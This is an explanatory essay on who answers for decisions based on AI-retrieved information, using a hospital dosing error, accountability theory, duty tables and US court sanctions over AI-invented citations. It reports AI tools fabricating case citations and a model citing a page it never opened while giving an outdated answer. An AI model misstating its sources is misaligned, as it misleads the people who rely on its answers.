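# Responsibility for decisions based on information retrieved by AI tools

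## What it means to answer for a decision based on retrieved information

People increasingly make decisions based on answers that AI systems assemble from outside material, such as web pages, a company's database or a patient's records. Engineers call the fetching of this material retrieval. Several parties contribute to such a decision. The decision-maker is the person who acts on the answer or signs the result. The deployer is the organisation that uses the AI system in its work. The providers are one or more companies that supplied the model, the assistant or the programs it draws on, and somebody else may own the sources. When the decision turns out to be wrong, it is often unclear which of them has to explain it, which deserves blame and which must pay.

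Lawyers and philosophers worked on questions like these long before AI, using ship's captains, doctors and civil servants as examples, and most of their distinctions still apply. AI adds a new step between the source and the decision, in which software selects the material and turns it into a sentence that someone can act on.

### From question to answer

The core of an AI assistant is a language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a piece of writing. To get this morning's laboratory results, it needs a tool, which is a program that the AI system can call, such as a web search, a database query or another AI system. Whatever the tool returns is the tool output, whether or not it is correct.

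Suppose a hospital gives its staff an AI assistant that can search patient records. A pharmacist has to decide whether a patient may have the full dose of a drug. Staff must halve the dose when the patient's kidney score, which drops as the kidneys get worse, falls below 30. The pharmacist asks the assistant whether the patient may have the full dose.

1. The hospital's software sends the model the question, together with a list of the available tools and a description of each.
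2. The model writes out a structured request. It names the records tool, the patient and the value wanted.
3. The hospital's software runs the query.
4. The records tool returns a score of 34 with the status "ok", from a test nine days old, and the software adds this to the conversation.
5. The model continues from everything now in the conversation. It could request another tool, but here it produces an answer: the full dose is fine.
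6. The pharmacist approves the full dose.

The patient's true score that day is 27. The patient gets double the permitted dose and, let us suppose, comes to harm.

The model never goes into the records itself. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, explains that the model only writes a request, which other code carries out before returning the result. Deployers run most tools in their own software. For web search and a few others, Anthropic's servers run the tool, sometimes several times, before the deployer's software receives a response. So "the AI looked it up" can describe work done by two or three organisations.

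The status "ok" also means only that the tool ran without reporting an error. Under the format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a tool result carries an identifier, optional content and an optional error flag, which programmers set when the tool fails to run, for example because the network is down. No standard field shows whether the value is right or recent, and a result with no content is still valid. In the hospital, the query ran properly and returned the correct score for the day of the test. The mistake was to conclude from "34 nine days ago" that "the full dose is fine today". That is an inference, a conclusion that goes beyond what the retrieved material states.

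### Five things people mean by "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story to show the different senses of the word "responsible", which Karin Boxer discusses in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. A captain is responsible for the safety of his passengers. He gets drunk every night of the voyage and is responsible for the loss of the ship. He maintains that the winter storms were responsible. The courts find him responsible in criminal and civil proceedings, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. A storm can be responsible only in the sense of causing the loss.

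*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapted Hart's scheme to AI and kept four senses of responsibility: causal, role, legal liability and moral. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as summarised in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), has five. One of them, virtue, concerns how trustworthy a person or organisation is, so it describes character more than any single decision. The Declaration also puts moral responsibility and answerability under one question. The two are distinct in the hospital case, so it is better to ask separately who caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it, who deserves blame, who is liable and who is answerable.

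Causing the harm is the loosest of these. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. The old test result, the assistant's answer and the pharmacist's approval all belong to such a set, since without any one of them the others would not have been enough. So does the decision by whoever configured the records tool to return the last stored score, however old. The test produces a long, unranked list of causes, and software is one of them, just as the storm was. NHS England advises people who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because it is associated with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overdone, since causing something is only one of the conditions for blame or liability.

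Duties come with roles. The pharmacist has a duty to get the dose right, and the hospital has duties about which systems it gives staff. The AI assistant has a task but no duties. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot hold duties because it is not a legal person, and because it cannot choose to act differently and so is not a moral agent. They also set standards for assigning duties fairly. A duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. A hospital that tells its pharmacists to verify every answer but sets a pace that leaves no time to do so fails to meet at least the last two standards.

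Being liable means the law obliges someone to compensate for a harm or accept a penalty. For negligence in common-law countries, a claimant has to show that the other party owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Liability for negligence therefore depends partly on luck. If the patient had tolerated the overdose, there would be no claim, even though the pharmacist would have done the same thing. Liability can also fall on a party that did nothing wrong itself, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake.

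### Answering to someone

The most useful account of answerability comes from outside AI. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens asks how one could tell whether the institutions of the European Union are accountable. He treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Consequences need only be possible, so a forum that hears the explanation and takes no further action has still held the actor to account.

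Some papers, such as *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, use "answerability" to mean only giving reasons. A wider sense that includes judgement and consequences works better in the hospital, because it excludes both the assistant's own explanations and openness by itself. A user can ask the assistant why the full dose was fine and get a paragraph of reasons, but the assistant faces no consequences if those reasons are bad. Bovens argues that transparency falls short of accountability because it need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. A perfect log of every tool call makes it easier for a hospital to explain its decisions, but the hospital answers to nobody until some forum can demand the log and act on it.

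The pharmacist answers to several forums: a manager, a professional disciplinary body and perhaps a court. They will ask different questions, and Bovens warns that they may reach different verdicts on the same conduct. They also face what he calls the problem of many hands, which is that outsiders find it difficult to work out who contributed what. A forum can avoid this problem by holding the organisation as a whole to account. Bovens thinks it morally more adequate to judge each person on his or her own contribution, as medical tribunals do, but that takes much more evidence.

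Having to answer for a decision does not imply guilt. The pharmacist must explain the approval even if the explanation is a complete defence.

### When blame is fair

Whether it is a defence depends on two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces back to Aristotle. A person deserves blame for an action only if they had enough control over it and were in the right state of knowledge about it.

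The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes one standard notion of control as the ability to do otherwise. The pharmacist had that ability, since nobody forced the approval and a fresh blood test would have given a result of 27.

Knowledge is harder to judge. The pharmacist knew that this was a full dose but not that it was an overdose. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives a comparable example, in which John presses what he takes for a light switch, starts a treadmill, and Mary falls off it and breaks an arm. His ignorance seems to excuse him. But if he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread, or walked past a warning sign above the button, he would be to blame for his ignorance, and most philosophers hold that culpable ignorance does not excuse, or not completely. Holly Smith calls the earlier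 lapse a "benighting act", and not asking for the date of a kidney test looks like one.

Philosophers disagree about what makes the lapse itself blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy have argued that the person must have been aware at the time that it was wrong. If not, blame depends on an earlier lapse that must meet the same test, so very few people who act in ignorance deserve blame. Their opponents reply that this excuses too many people, since a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy despite not thinking of the allergy at the time. For professionals, the opponents seem to be right. A pharmacist knows that kidney scores change, and a standard of care would mean little if failing to think of that were an excuse.

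The same two conditions apply to whoever let the records tool return a score of any age with the status "ok". That person controlled that choice and could have foreseen that someone would dose a patient on an old score, but tends not to be blamed. Porter and colleagues describe the clinician as a possible "liability sink", who absorbs the liability for a faulty system because he or she is the easiest person to sue. Their road example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures. Some writers go further and think there can be harms involving AI for which nobody meets both conditions, a so-called responsibility gap.

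### What a citation changes

If the assistant's answer had linked to the laboratory record, the pharmacist could have checked the date of the test with one click, and not knowing it would be much harder to excuse. An answer that comes only from a model's training has no such record to open. Retrieval helps with responsibility because it lets people check the source, but only if they use the link.

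People mostly don't check the sources that AI tools cite. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in each reply. Some saw no citations and others saw one or five, and for part of the group the citations were random ones taken from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five raised it no more than one. Of 1,976 answers with a citation, participants checked 193, just under 10%. Those who checked reported lower trust, perhaps because they checked when they already had doubts. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) found a similar pattern with twelve students and nine AI systems. Rates of hovering and clicking stayed below 25% on every system, while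 satisfaction stayed high.

For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser and interviewed them. For most answers, the presence of citations was enough to convince them. One participant, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, judged a cited site reliable from its address and its link to the National Health Service. The participant checked what the site was about only when the interviewer asked, and found that it described "Sage and Thyme", a training scheme for talking to people in distress.

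*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that users who voted between pairs of answers favoured those with more citations, and that irrelevant citations were associated with approval almost as strongly as supporting ones. But *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by researchers who had access to the sources, and found that more citations made an answer slightly less likely to win. A pharmacist's expertise may well help, then, but those researchers had the job of judging answers, while a pharmacist has to get through prescriptions. Checking sources is still worth the effort. *When Should I Trust This?* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that people who verified the sources got better at telling when to rely on an AI answer, though some still relied on it too much.

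The system may not have opened the source either. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on facts that had changed after the models were trained. Search greatly helped every model, but GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, opened no page in 53.6% of its searches and answered from the short previews in the results list. When asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, it ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, citing PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Across the seven model set-ups tested on a fixed set of search results, 6.4% of answers based only on previews were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened.

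So an answer can include a link to a source that neither the software nor the reader has checked it against. A disciplinary tribunal would count the link against the pharmacist, who could have opened the record. If the link was the hospital's main safeguard, it ought to count against the hospital too, because anyone who had looked at these studies could have foreseen that a busy reader probably wouldn't open it.

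## Mapping the steps and naming who answers for each

Before anyone is harmed, a hospital can settle much of this by listing the steps between the laboratory and the dose and deciding who is responsible for each. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) calls this forward-looking responsibility, as opposed to working out afterwards who caused a failure. Responsibility is easier to assign at this stage because nobody is defending themselves yet.

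### Listing the handoffs

An organisation can map the steps from the log of one real answer. For each point where information passed from one holder to the next, it should record what could go wrong, who could see it, who could prevent it and who will answer for it. It should then repeat this with a few more answers, because the route can vary. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) point out in *Redrawing the AI Map* that an AI system that picks its own tools may make different tool calls when it gets the same question twice. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends a similar exercise for security, in which an organisation traces how untrusted data could move through its workflows.

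Suppose one company built the hospital's records tool and another supplies the assistant, including its model. The kidney score then passes through eight points. The index is the stored copy that the tool searches, and the wrapper is the code that turns the model's request into a query and packages the results.

| Point | What can go wrong | Who can see it | Who can prevent it | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
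| Source | The laboratory files a score under the wrong patient or without the time of the sample | Laboratory staff | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| Index | A new score has not reached the stored copy | Anyone who compares the copy with the laboratory's system | Hospital records team | Hospital |
| Search | The model's request names the wrong patient or test | Anyone who reads the request in the log | Hospital, by having its software fill in the patient | Hospital |
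| Wrapper | The code returns the last score, however old, with the status "ok" | Builder, and the hospital if it tests with old scores | Builder | Builder |
| Model's reading | The model treats an old score as today's | Anyone who reads the log, if the date is in it | Hospital through its instructions, provider through the model | Hospital |
| Model's report | "The full dose is fine" omits the score and its date | Pharmacist | Hospital, by requiring both in every answer | Hospital |
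| Person's reading | The pharmacist assumes that something has already checked the date | Pharmacist | Pharmacist, given time and access to the record | Pharmacist |
| Action | The pharmacist approves the full dose when the true score is 27 | Nobody, without a new blood test | Pharmacist, by ordering one | Pharmacist |

The third column needs the most care, because an error that is obvious at one step can be invisible at the next. If the wrapper drops the date, the model and the pharmacist both receive only the number 34, and neither can tell that it is old without checking the laboratory's record. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026), which proposes a way to divide credit and blame among the steps of an AI agent's work, gives an example from shopping. A user asks for one item, but the agent selects another and then checks whether that wrong item is in stock. The stock check is only a consequence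 of the first mistake, because nothing has yet revealed the mismatch. If the agent carries on after the mismatch appears, that is a new failure, a missed correction.

The same test applies to the assistant. If the tool output held only the score, the model's error came from the builder. If the output also included the date, the model missed it, and the hospital has to explain why its instructions and testing didn't prevent this.

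Warnings can also disappear when one AI system passes work to another. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a reviewer who finds that a summary needs security approval before it leaves the company, and that the approval is missing. The next agent receives only the instruction to send the summary. In much the same way, "34, nine days ago" turns into "the full dose is fine."

The hospital answers for four of the eight points, mostly because software has no duties and someone must answer for what it does. The hospital chose the assistant and wrote its instructions. IMDA likewise holds that the organisations deploying AI agents and the people overseeing them remain accountable for what the agents do. The January version of its framework sets out a simplified supply chain of model developers, system providers, tool providers, the deployer and the users. According to Baker McKenzie's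 *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the May update further separates companies that provide a platform from those that build systems or apps. The January chain does not include source owners, so a hospital that copied it would leave out its laboratory.

### What justifies giving someone a duty

People will argue about the last column of the map, and they will appeal to different grounds.

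Control is the most obvious basis for responsibility. The builder decided what the records tool returns, so the builder should answer for it. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) applies this reasoning to an agent that was navigating websites. From a record of the run, it assigns responsibility to the developer of one of the agent's skills, who had not set limits on retrieval, and to the agent's developer, who had deployed the parts without verifying that they worked together. But nearly everyone has some control. The pharmacist, the builder and the hospital could each have stopped the overdose, and control alone does not rank them.

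Requiring knowledge limits responsibility to those who knew of the danger or could have foreseen it. A company that builds tools for hospitals can foresee that someone will use the result to set a patient's dose, whereas a company that supplies a general-purpose model may know nothing about kidney scores. But if responsibility depends on knowledge, people have a reason not to look for dangers. They therefore also need a duty to investigate, for example by testing the tool on cases where the patient's last score is months old.

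Another factor is the capacity to prevent the harm. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, a paper about software teams that approve code written by AI, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) say that a person has capacity for a decision if they can work out, in the time available, what it rests on and how it might fail. This takes time, attention and access to the original material as well as expertise, so a very good pharmacist who cannot open the laboratory record lacks capacity.

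Assigning responsibility by formal role helps because everyone knows the roles beforehand. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) uses the term "responsibility anchor" for a person or organisational role with formal authority to accept or reject the remaining risk. It adds that the role must actually have that authority, which a job title does not guarantee.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes a stricter view, in which each party downstream is responsible for accepting what it receives and the end user has final responsibility for using the chain at all. This has the advantage of leaving no gaps, but it makes the pharmacist responsible for defects that were never visible. The paper does allow for a tool that fails to make its best effort to keep its advertised promises, so the wording of a tool's description matters. The tool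 kept its promise if the builder advertised the "latest" kidney score, but not if the builder advertised the "current" one.

The last ground is how much work checking takes. If the pharmacists approve 200 doses a day on the assistant's answers, and it takes half a minute to open the laboratory record and look at the date, checking takes 100 minutes a day, and people will skip some of it. The builder could change the code once so that the tool returns the date with every score, so on this ground the builder should supply the date. But the pharmacist still has to read it, and may be the only one who knows that the patient has been vomiting for two days and that even yesterday's score could be wrong.

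When these grounds conflict, it seems best for whoever can see the problem and check it most easily to do the check, and for the person with the formal role to answer for whether it happens. Capacity overrides the other grounds, so if the person listed lacks the time or access, the hospital should either provide them or give the duty to someone else.

### When a duty can move to an outside supplier

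The cost of checking is also half of Hydari and Muzaffar's theory of accountability boundaries. They ask why some work moves to outside suppliers once AI makes it easy to connect to them, while other work stays where it is. They distinguish the interface boundary, where the user makes a request and software routes it, from the accountability boundary, where the evidence, review, signature and responsibility lie. AI assistants easily move the interface boundary, but the accountability boundary may not move with it.

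The theory predicts that organisations will buy work as a component if it is easy to check that the output is correct, complete and defensible, and if responsibility for it can pass to someone else by contract, professional rules or ordinary practice. If either condition fails, they will keep the accountable part in their own hands, though they may still use outside computing for it. Certificates, warranties and insurance can make up for output that is hard to check, because the customer then relies on the assurance. Organisations split some bundles of work, buying the easy parts and keeping the commitment themselves.

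Legal research is Hydari and Muzaffar's example of work that can be outsourced. The output is a list or summary of authorities. A lawyer can look up each case and passage, and the supplier can warrant that its citations are accurate and its database reliable. The lawyer still answers for any brief that uses the research, but Hydari and Muzaffar treat the brief as a separate output with its own accountability.

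In an audit, software can fetch invoices, compare contracts and flag anomalies, but the auditor's conclusion depends on judging whether the evidence is good enough and which errors are large enough to matter. That conclusion has no standing without supporting documents and a signature. Similarly, judging a recommendation from clinical decision support software takes knowledge of the patient, and the clinician remains responsible whichever company made the software.

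Hydari and Muzaffar say that these examples illustrate the theory but do not test it. The legal example also looks more favorable than it should. Something easy to check may still go unchecked, as most of the citations in Ding and colleagues' study did. A lawyer can look up every case on a list but cannot easily tell which cases are missing, so Hydari and Muzaffar seem optimistic in including coverage among the things a user can check. A warranty of coverage would be worth more to the lawyer than a warranty of accurate citations.

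Responsibility also passes to another party only if that party agrees to take it. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined providers' terms of service and found that they treat an AI agent's actions as an extension of the user's intent, so users are responsible for the output however much the agent did by itself. It suggests attaching responsibility to separate events, such as starting an action, approving a plan, executing a change and putting it into service. How a court would interpret such terms is a legal question, but a hospital should not assume that a supplier has accepted a duty just because it would be sensible for the supplier to do so.

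Under this theory, the hospital can leave fetching a score and its date to an outside builder. That step is easy to verify against the laboratory's record, so the builder can warrant it. The hospital and the pharmacist must still decide whether this patient may have the full dose today. In the example, the retrieval worked as designed, and the patient was harmed by the dosing decision.

Hydari and Muzaffar describe a further problem, "rule debt", which builds up when an organisation's rules move from its managed systems into informal instructions to an AI system. Suppose someone typed "halve the dose below 30" into the assistant's instructions. If the hospital later raises the limit to 35, the instruction will stay at 30 until somebody remembers to update it, and it may have no owner, version history or tests. The rule therefore needs its own line in the duty table.

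### The responsibility matrix

Organisations commonly record duties in a responsibility assignment matrix, or RACI matrix, which has activities down the side, roles along the top and letters in the cells. R, for responsible, marks those who do the work. A, for accountable, marks the one person with "yes or no authority", a phrase quoted in *Designing for Accountable Agents*. This role is close to what "answerable" means here. C marks people to consult beforehand, and I marks people to inform.

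*HADA* (Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta, 2025) includes a matrix for a prototype in which AI agents surround a bank's loan-decision model. The paper presents the matrix as one illustrative arrangement. Six of its eight rows are below.

| Activity | Chief credit officer | Business manager | Data scientist | Customer | Audit manager | Ethics manager | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the model's target | A | R | I | | | | I |
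| Optimising the model | I | C | A, R | | | | I |
| Approving it for use | I | A, R | C | | I | I | C |
| Deciding an individual loan | | A | | C | | | R |
| Auditing a loan decision | I | I | C | I | A, R | I | C |
| Creating work assignments | I | C | C | I | C | C | A, R |

The row for an individual loan is the clearest use of the tool. The AI system decides, and a business manager answers for the result. The manager cannot look at every loan but can approve or reject each version of the model, so the manager's letter in that row comes with some power over the result.

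Other rows show how much it matters who gets only an I, or no letter at all. In the scenario that Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta scripted, a data scientist finds that adding the applicant's postcode reduces credit losses. Postcode is closely related to income, so the change can introduce bias. Nobody objects until a customer complains, and the ethics manager then removes the postcode. The matrix makes that outcome likely, because the ethics manager has no letter for optimising the model and only an I for approving it. Giving the ethics manager a C in either row would have taken little effort.

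The AI system is listed as both responsible and accountable for creating work assignments. Software can do that task but cannot bear consequences, so whoever runs the system should be accountable.

The matrix also has no letter for the people entitled to demand an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out this gap in its own matrix, where the external layer is neither accountable for anything nor consulted on anything, although every record is ultimately meant for it. A hospital can fix this by writing down a record for each duty, in a form that a patient's lawyer or an inspector could follow.

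### Names without power, and people who rely on each other

A full matrix can still fail if the person marked accountable cannot change anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* remarks that a council which can recommend but not decide is a committee. Individuals can lack the power to decide too. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers, five of them in finance, where automated systems approved or refused loans and staff told the customers. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one banker said. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical events or natural disasters. They thought the system had missed something important in these cases, but they had little means of adding it. The loan matrix above has no column for these staff, although they are the people customers ask.

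Whoever approves a decision needs time to verify it as much as permission to make it. Romanchuk and Bondar compare the rate at which decisions arrive with the rate at which a person can properly verify them. If a proper check takes three minutes, a pharmacist can verify 20 decisions an hour. If the pharmacist approves 60 an hour, the signature no longer shows that anybody understood the decision. Romanchuk and Bondar use the term "responsibility vacuum" for cases where a decision takes effect and nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to verify it. They argue that extra automatic checks can make this worse, because a busy reviewer looks at the green ticks instead of the original material.

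They derive this from assumptions, not measurements. Their claim that review stops working entirely past some threshold seems too strong, since a pharmacist with one minute could still check the date and skip the rest. But their remedy is useful. Above a certain rate, someone should answer for the whole stream of decisions, including how fast it runs.

Assigning one duty to two people can be as bad as assigning it to no one. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) lets two people share an A and treats it as a requirement for two signatures. This works if each person checks something the other does not, but often they rely on each other instead. For example, the builder may reasonably assume that the hospital will set an age limit for scores, the hospital may reasonably assume that pharmacists check dates, and the pharmacists may reasonably assume that the system would not show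 them an out-of-date score.

In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) had six AI agents handle steps in a supply chain and file reports, with each agent seeing only its own company's information. Arslan planted a defect at one step and asked a separate model, the auditor, to find where it had entered. In one set of runs, in cases where no agent had named the right step, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time from the agents' reports, compared with 20% for random guessing. Given the underlying documents for the same cases, it was right 60.3% of the time. Deleting the line in which each agent named its suspect raised the auditor's accuracy with the reports to 45.2%. But where an agent had already named the right step, the deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.

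So a second checker who reads the first checker's conclusion mostly repeats it, which helps only when the first one was right. In the hospital, anyone who reviews the pharmacist's approvals should work from the laboratory record. Arslan had also predicted that, as the chain grew longer, agents would become worse at raising problems if told they shared responsibility than if told each held it individually. The results did not support this.

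### A duty table for the hospital

The table below replaces the letters with a post, a check and a record for each duty. The hospital should keep the name of the current holder beside each post, and the outside companies should supply the names for their own posts.

| Party | Duty | Holder | Check | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Store every score with the right patient and the time of the sample | Head of biochemistry | The system refuses a score with no sample time, and staff compare a monthly sample with the original results | The stored result and any correction, with who made it |
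| Builder of the records tool | Return the date with every score, and an error when there is no score | Builder's product manager for the tool | Tests before each release with old, missing and corrected scores | Test results and the dated description of the tool |
| Hospital | Keep the stored copy of the results up to date | Head of the records team | A daily comparison with the laboratory's system | Time of each update and any failures |
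| Hospital | Set the dose rule and the greatest age of score it allows, and keep the assistant's instructions in line with both | Chief pharmacist | A comparison of the instructions with the official rule whenever either changes | Dated versions of the rule and the instructions |
| Hospital | Approve the assistant for use, accept the remaining risk and switch it off if necessary | Medical director | A walk through the map of handoffs before launch and after each change to a tool or model | Signed approval that lists the risks accepted |
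| Hospital | Give pharmacists time and access to check | Pharmacy manager | Approvals per hour against the time a proper check takes | Weekly figures and the staffing decisions that followed |
| Assistant's provider | Log every request and tool output, and give notice before changing the model | Provider's service manager for the hospital | The hospital reruns a fixed set of test questions after each notice | The log and the notices |
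| Pharmacist | Confirm the score and its date in the laboratory record, and order a new test if it is too old | The pharmacist who signs | A senior pharmacist compares a sample of approvals with the laboratory record | The approval, with the score, the sample date and the reason for any exception |

Each row names one person who answers for the step, even where several people do the work. The pharmacist's row depends on most of the others, because the pharmacist can compare the date with an age limit only if the chief pharmacist has set one and the pharmacist has enough time.

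The provider's row is the most likely to stay empty, because the hospital cannot add duties to another company's terms on its own. IMDA advises organisations to clarify each party's obligations in their contracts and, where gaps remain, to reconsider whether the system still meets their tolerance for risk. When a supplier's product lacks features such as logs of tool calls, it also suggests using in-house alternatives or limiting how the product is used. If this provider will not promise notice of changes, the medical director's office can run the hospital's test questions every week. If the provider will not supply logs, the hospital's own software can keep them, because requests to the records tool already pass through that software.

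The table also has to work at night and on weekends. If the medical director is the only person who may switch the assistant off, the hospital needs to add a deputy with the same authority to that row, in case nobody can reach the director.

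## What courts and laws require of each party

The hospital can write its own duty table, but a patient who sues will rely on the law. Courts mostly apply existing rules about professional care to decisions based on AI answers, and legislators have recently added some rules for organisations that build or use AI systems.

### The professional who signs

The clearest rulings concern lawyers in the United States, because anyone can look up whether a cited case exists. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document in a federal trial court certifies that he or she has made a reasonable inquiry and that the document's legal arguments have a basis in law. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the rule requires lawyers, at a minimum, to read the cases they cite.

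Judge Katherine Polk Failla applied this rule in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026) to Steven Feldman, who was defending Affable against a trademark claim. His brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Feldman had used AI programs to check the brief in three rounds but never checked the citations himself. When Failla demanded an explanation, his reply included a quotation that is not in the ruling he seemed to be quoting. He then filed a third document that cited another nonexistent case, although one of his earlier letters had cited the correct one.

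Feldman said he could not verify some citations because he had given up an expensive subscription to a legal database. But he also said he could use the main commercial databases at a bar association library and hadn't had time to go. Failla struck his filings and entered default judgment against his client, Affable, which lost without a decision on the merits. In October she ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had found and reported the fakes. She had cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman practised alone and had a limited ability to pay.

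Failla had to find bad faith, which is more than carelessness. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) explains that this did not require proof that Feldman knew the cases were invented. He had realised that fakes were very likely, given how he worked, and filed the briefs anyway. This is a legal counterpart of what philosophers call culpable ignorance.

In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Tennessee and three other states, sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers for filing briefs with more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact. Judge John Bush (2026) quoted a California ruling that no court filing should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". Even one fake case can justify a sanction. The lawyers had refused to tell the court whether they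 used AI, and LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the judges never expressly found that they had. The "read and verified" standard applied either way. Each lawyer had to pay $15,000, and together they owed their opponents' legal fees for three appeals and double costs. The court did not sanction their client because it had no evidence that he took part.

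Later that month, the Seventh Circuit was much milder in *Dec v. Mullin* (2026). An immigration lawyer's brief cited two nonexistent cases and contained an invented quotation. She denied using AI and said she had presumably copied the passage from another brief, which she could not find. The judges found this plausible, since the errors were few and mainly supported a point nobody disputed. They accepted her apology and publicly admonished her, with no other penalty. She also told them her firm's caseload had grown dramatically, but they did not list this among their reasons for leniency.

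The same court soon went further in another immigration appeal, *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*. About half of the cases cited in a lawyer's brief either did not exist or were falsely labeled as Seventh Circuit decisions, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026). The court fined the lawyer $5,000, Sawicki (2026) reported in *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse*.

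Penalties vary partly with the number of fakes and partly with how the lawyer responds after someone finds them. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming (quoted in a review of several of these orders by Vaquill, a legal data company, 2026).

### Co-signers, firms and opponents

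A lawyer who signs a colleague's work without reading it is still responsible for checking it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first widely known case involving AI research in a court filing, one New York lawyer did the research with ChatGPT and another signed the filing without reading the cases it cited. The judge found that both had acted in bad faith and imposed a single $5,000 penalty on both lawyers and their firm.

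In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (Wyoming, 2025), three lawyers signed motions in which eight of the nine cited cases did not exist. The judge fined the lawyer who had drafted them with his firm's AI tool $3,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case. The other two had not read the motions, and each had to pay $1,000. The judge adjusted the penalty to each lawyer's part in the error but did not accept trust in a colleague as a defence.

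Letting others file papers under one's name is worse still. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who let other people use his court login to file papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One filing still contained the line "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". The court held that he had abandoned a duty that a lawyer cannot delegate, made him and his client jointly responsible for a financial penalty, and referred him for discipline. Bush explains in a note on ghostwriting in *Whiting* that without such strictness, the true author of a document could escape liability for it.

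Courts have been less consistent about firms. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that escaped a sanction. It had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer at fault, who chaired its AI subcommittee, paid $2,500 himself. According to Vaquill, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit in *Lnu v. Blanche* fined each lawyer $2,500, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm.

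The judges in *Dec v. Mullin* also said it gave them pause, "albeit to a lesser degree", that opposing counsel had not caught the errors either. The National Law Review observed that this remark did not create a formal duty to audit an opponent's brief. But Failla's fee award suggests that lawyers who do check can be paid for it.

### The count so far

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. As of his 10 October 2026 update, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill. By Vaquill's count, US entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

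Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on such material, and a few in which someone only alleged it, so these figures are not counts of punished lawyers. In the United States, people representing themselves account for 885 entries and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction. Where an entry gives a sum of money, the median is $3,000. The figures also do not show that AI-assisted filings are getting worse, because nobody knows how many such filings there are, and opponents may be getting better at spotting fakes.

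In 466 of the 587 lawyers' entries, the record does not identify the AI tool. Some of the tools that courts did name are sold specially to lawyers, but these can also invent material. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that put their error rates at 17% to 33%. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product of the legal publisher Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". A supplier's warranty may therefore help a lawyer recover money, but a judge will not accept it as an excuse for the errors.

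### The organisation that deploys the system

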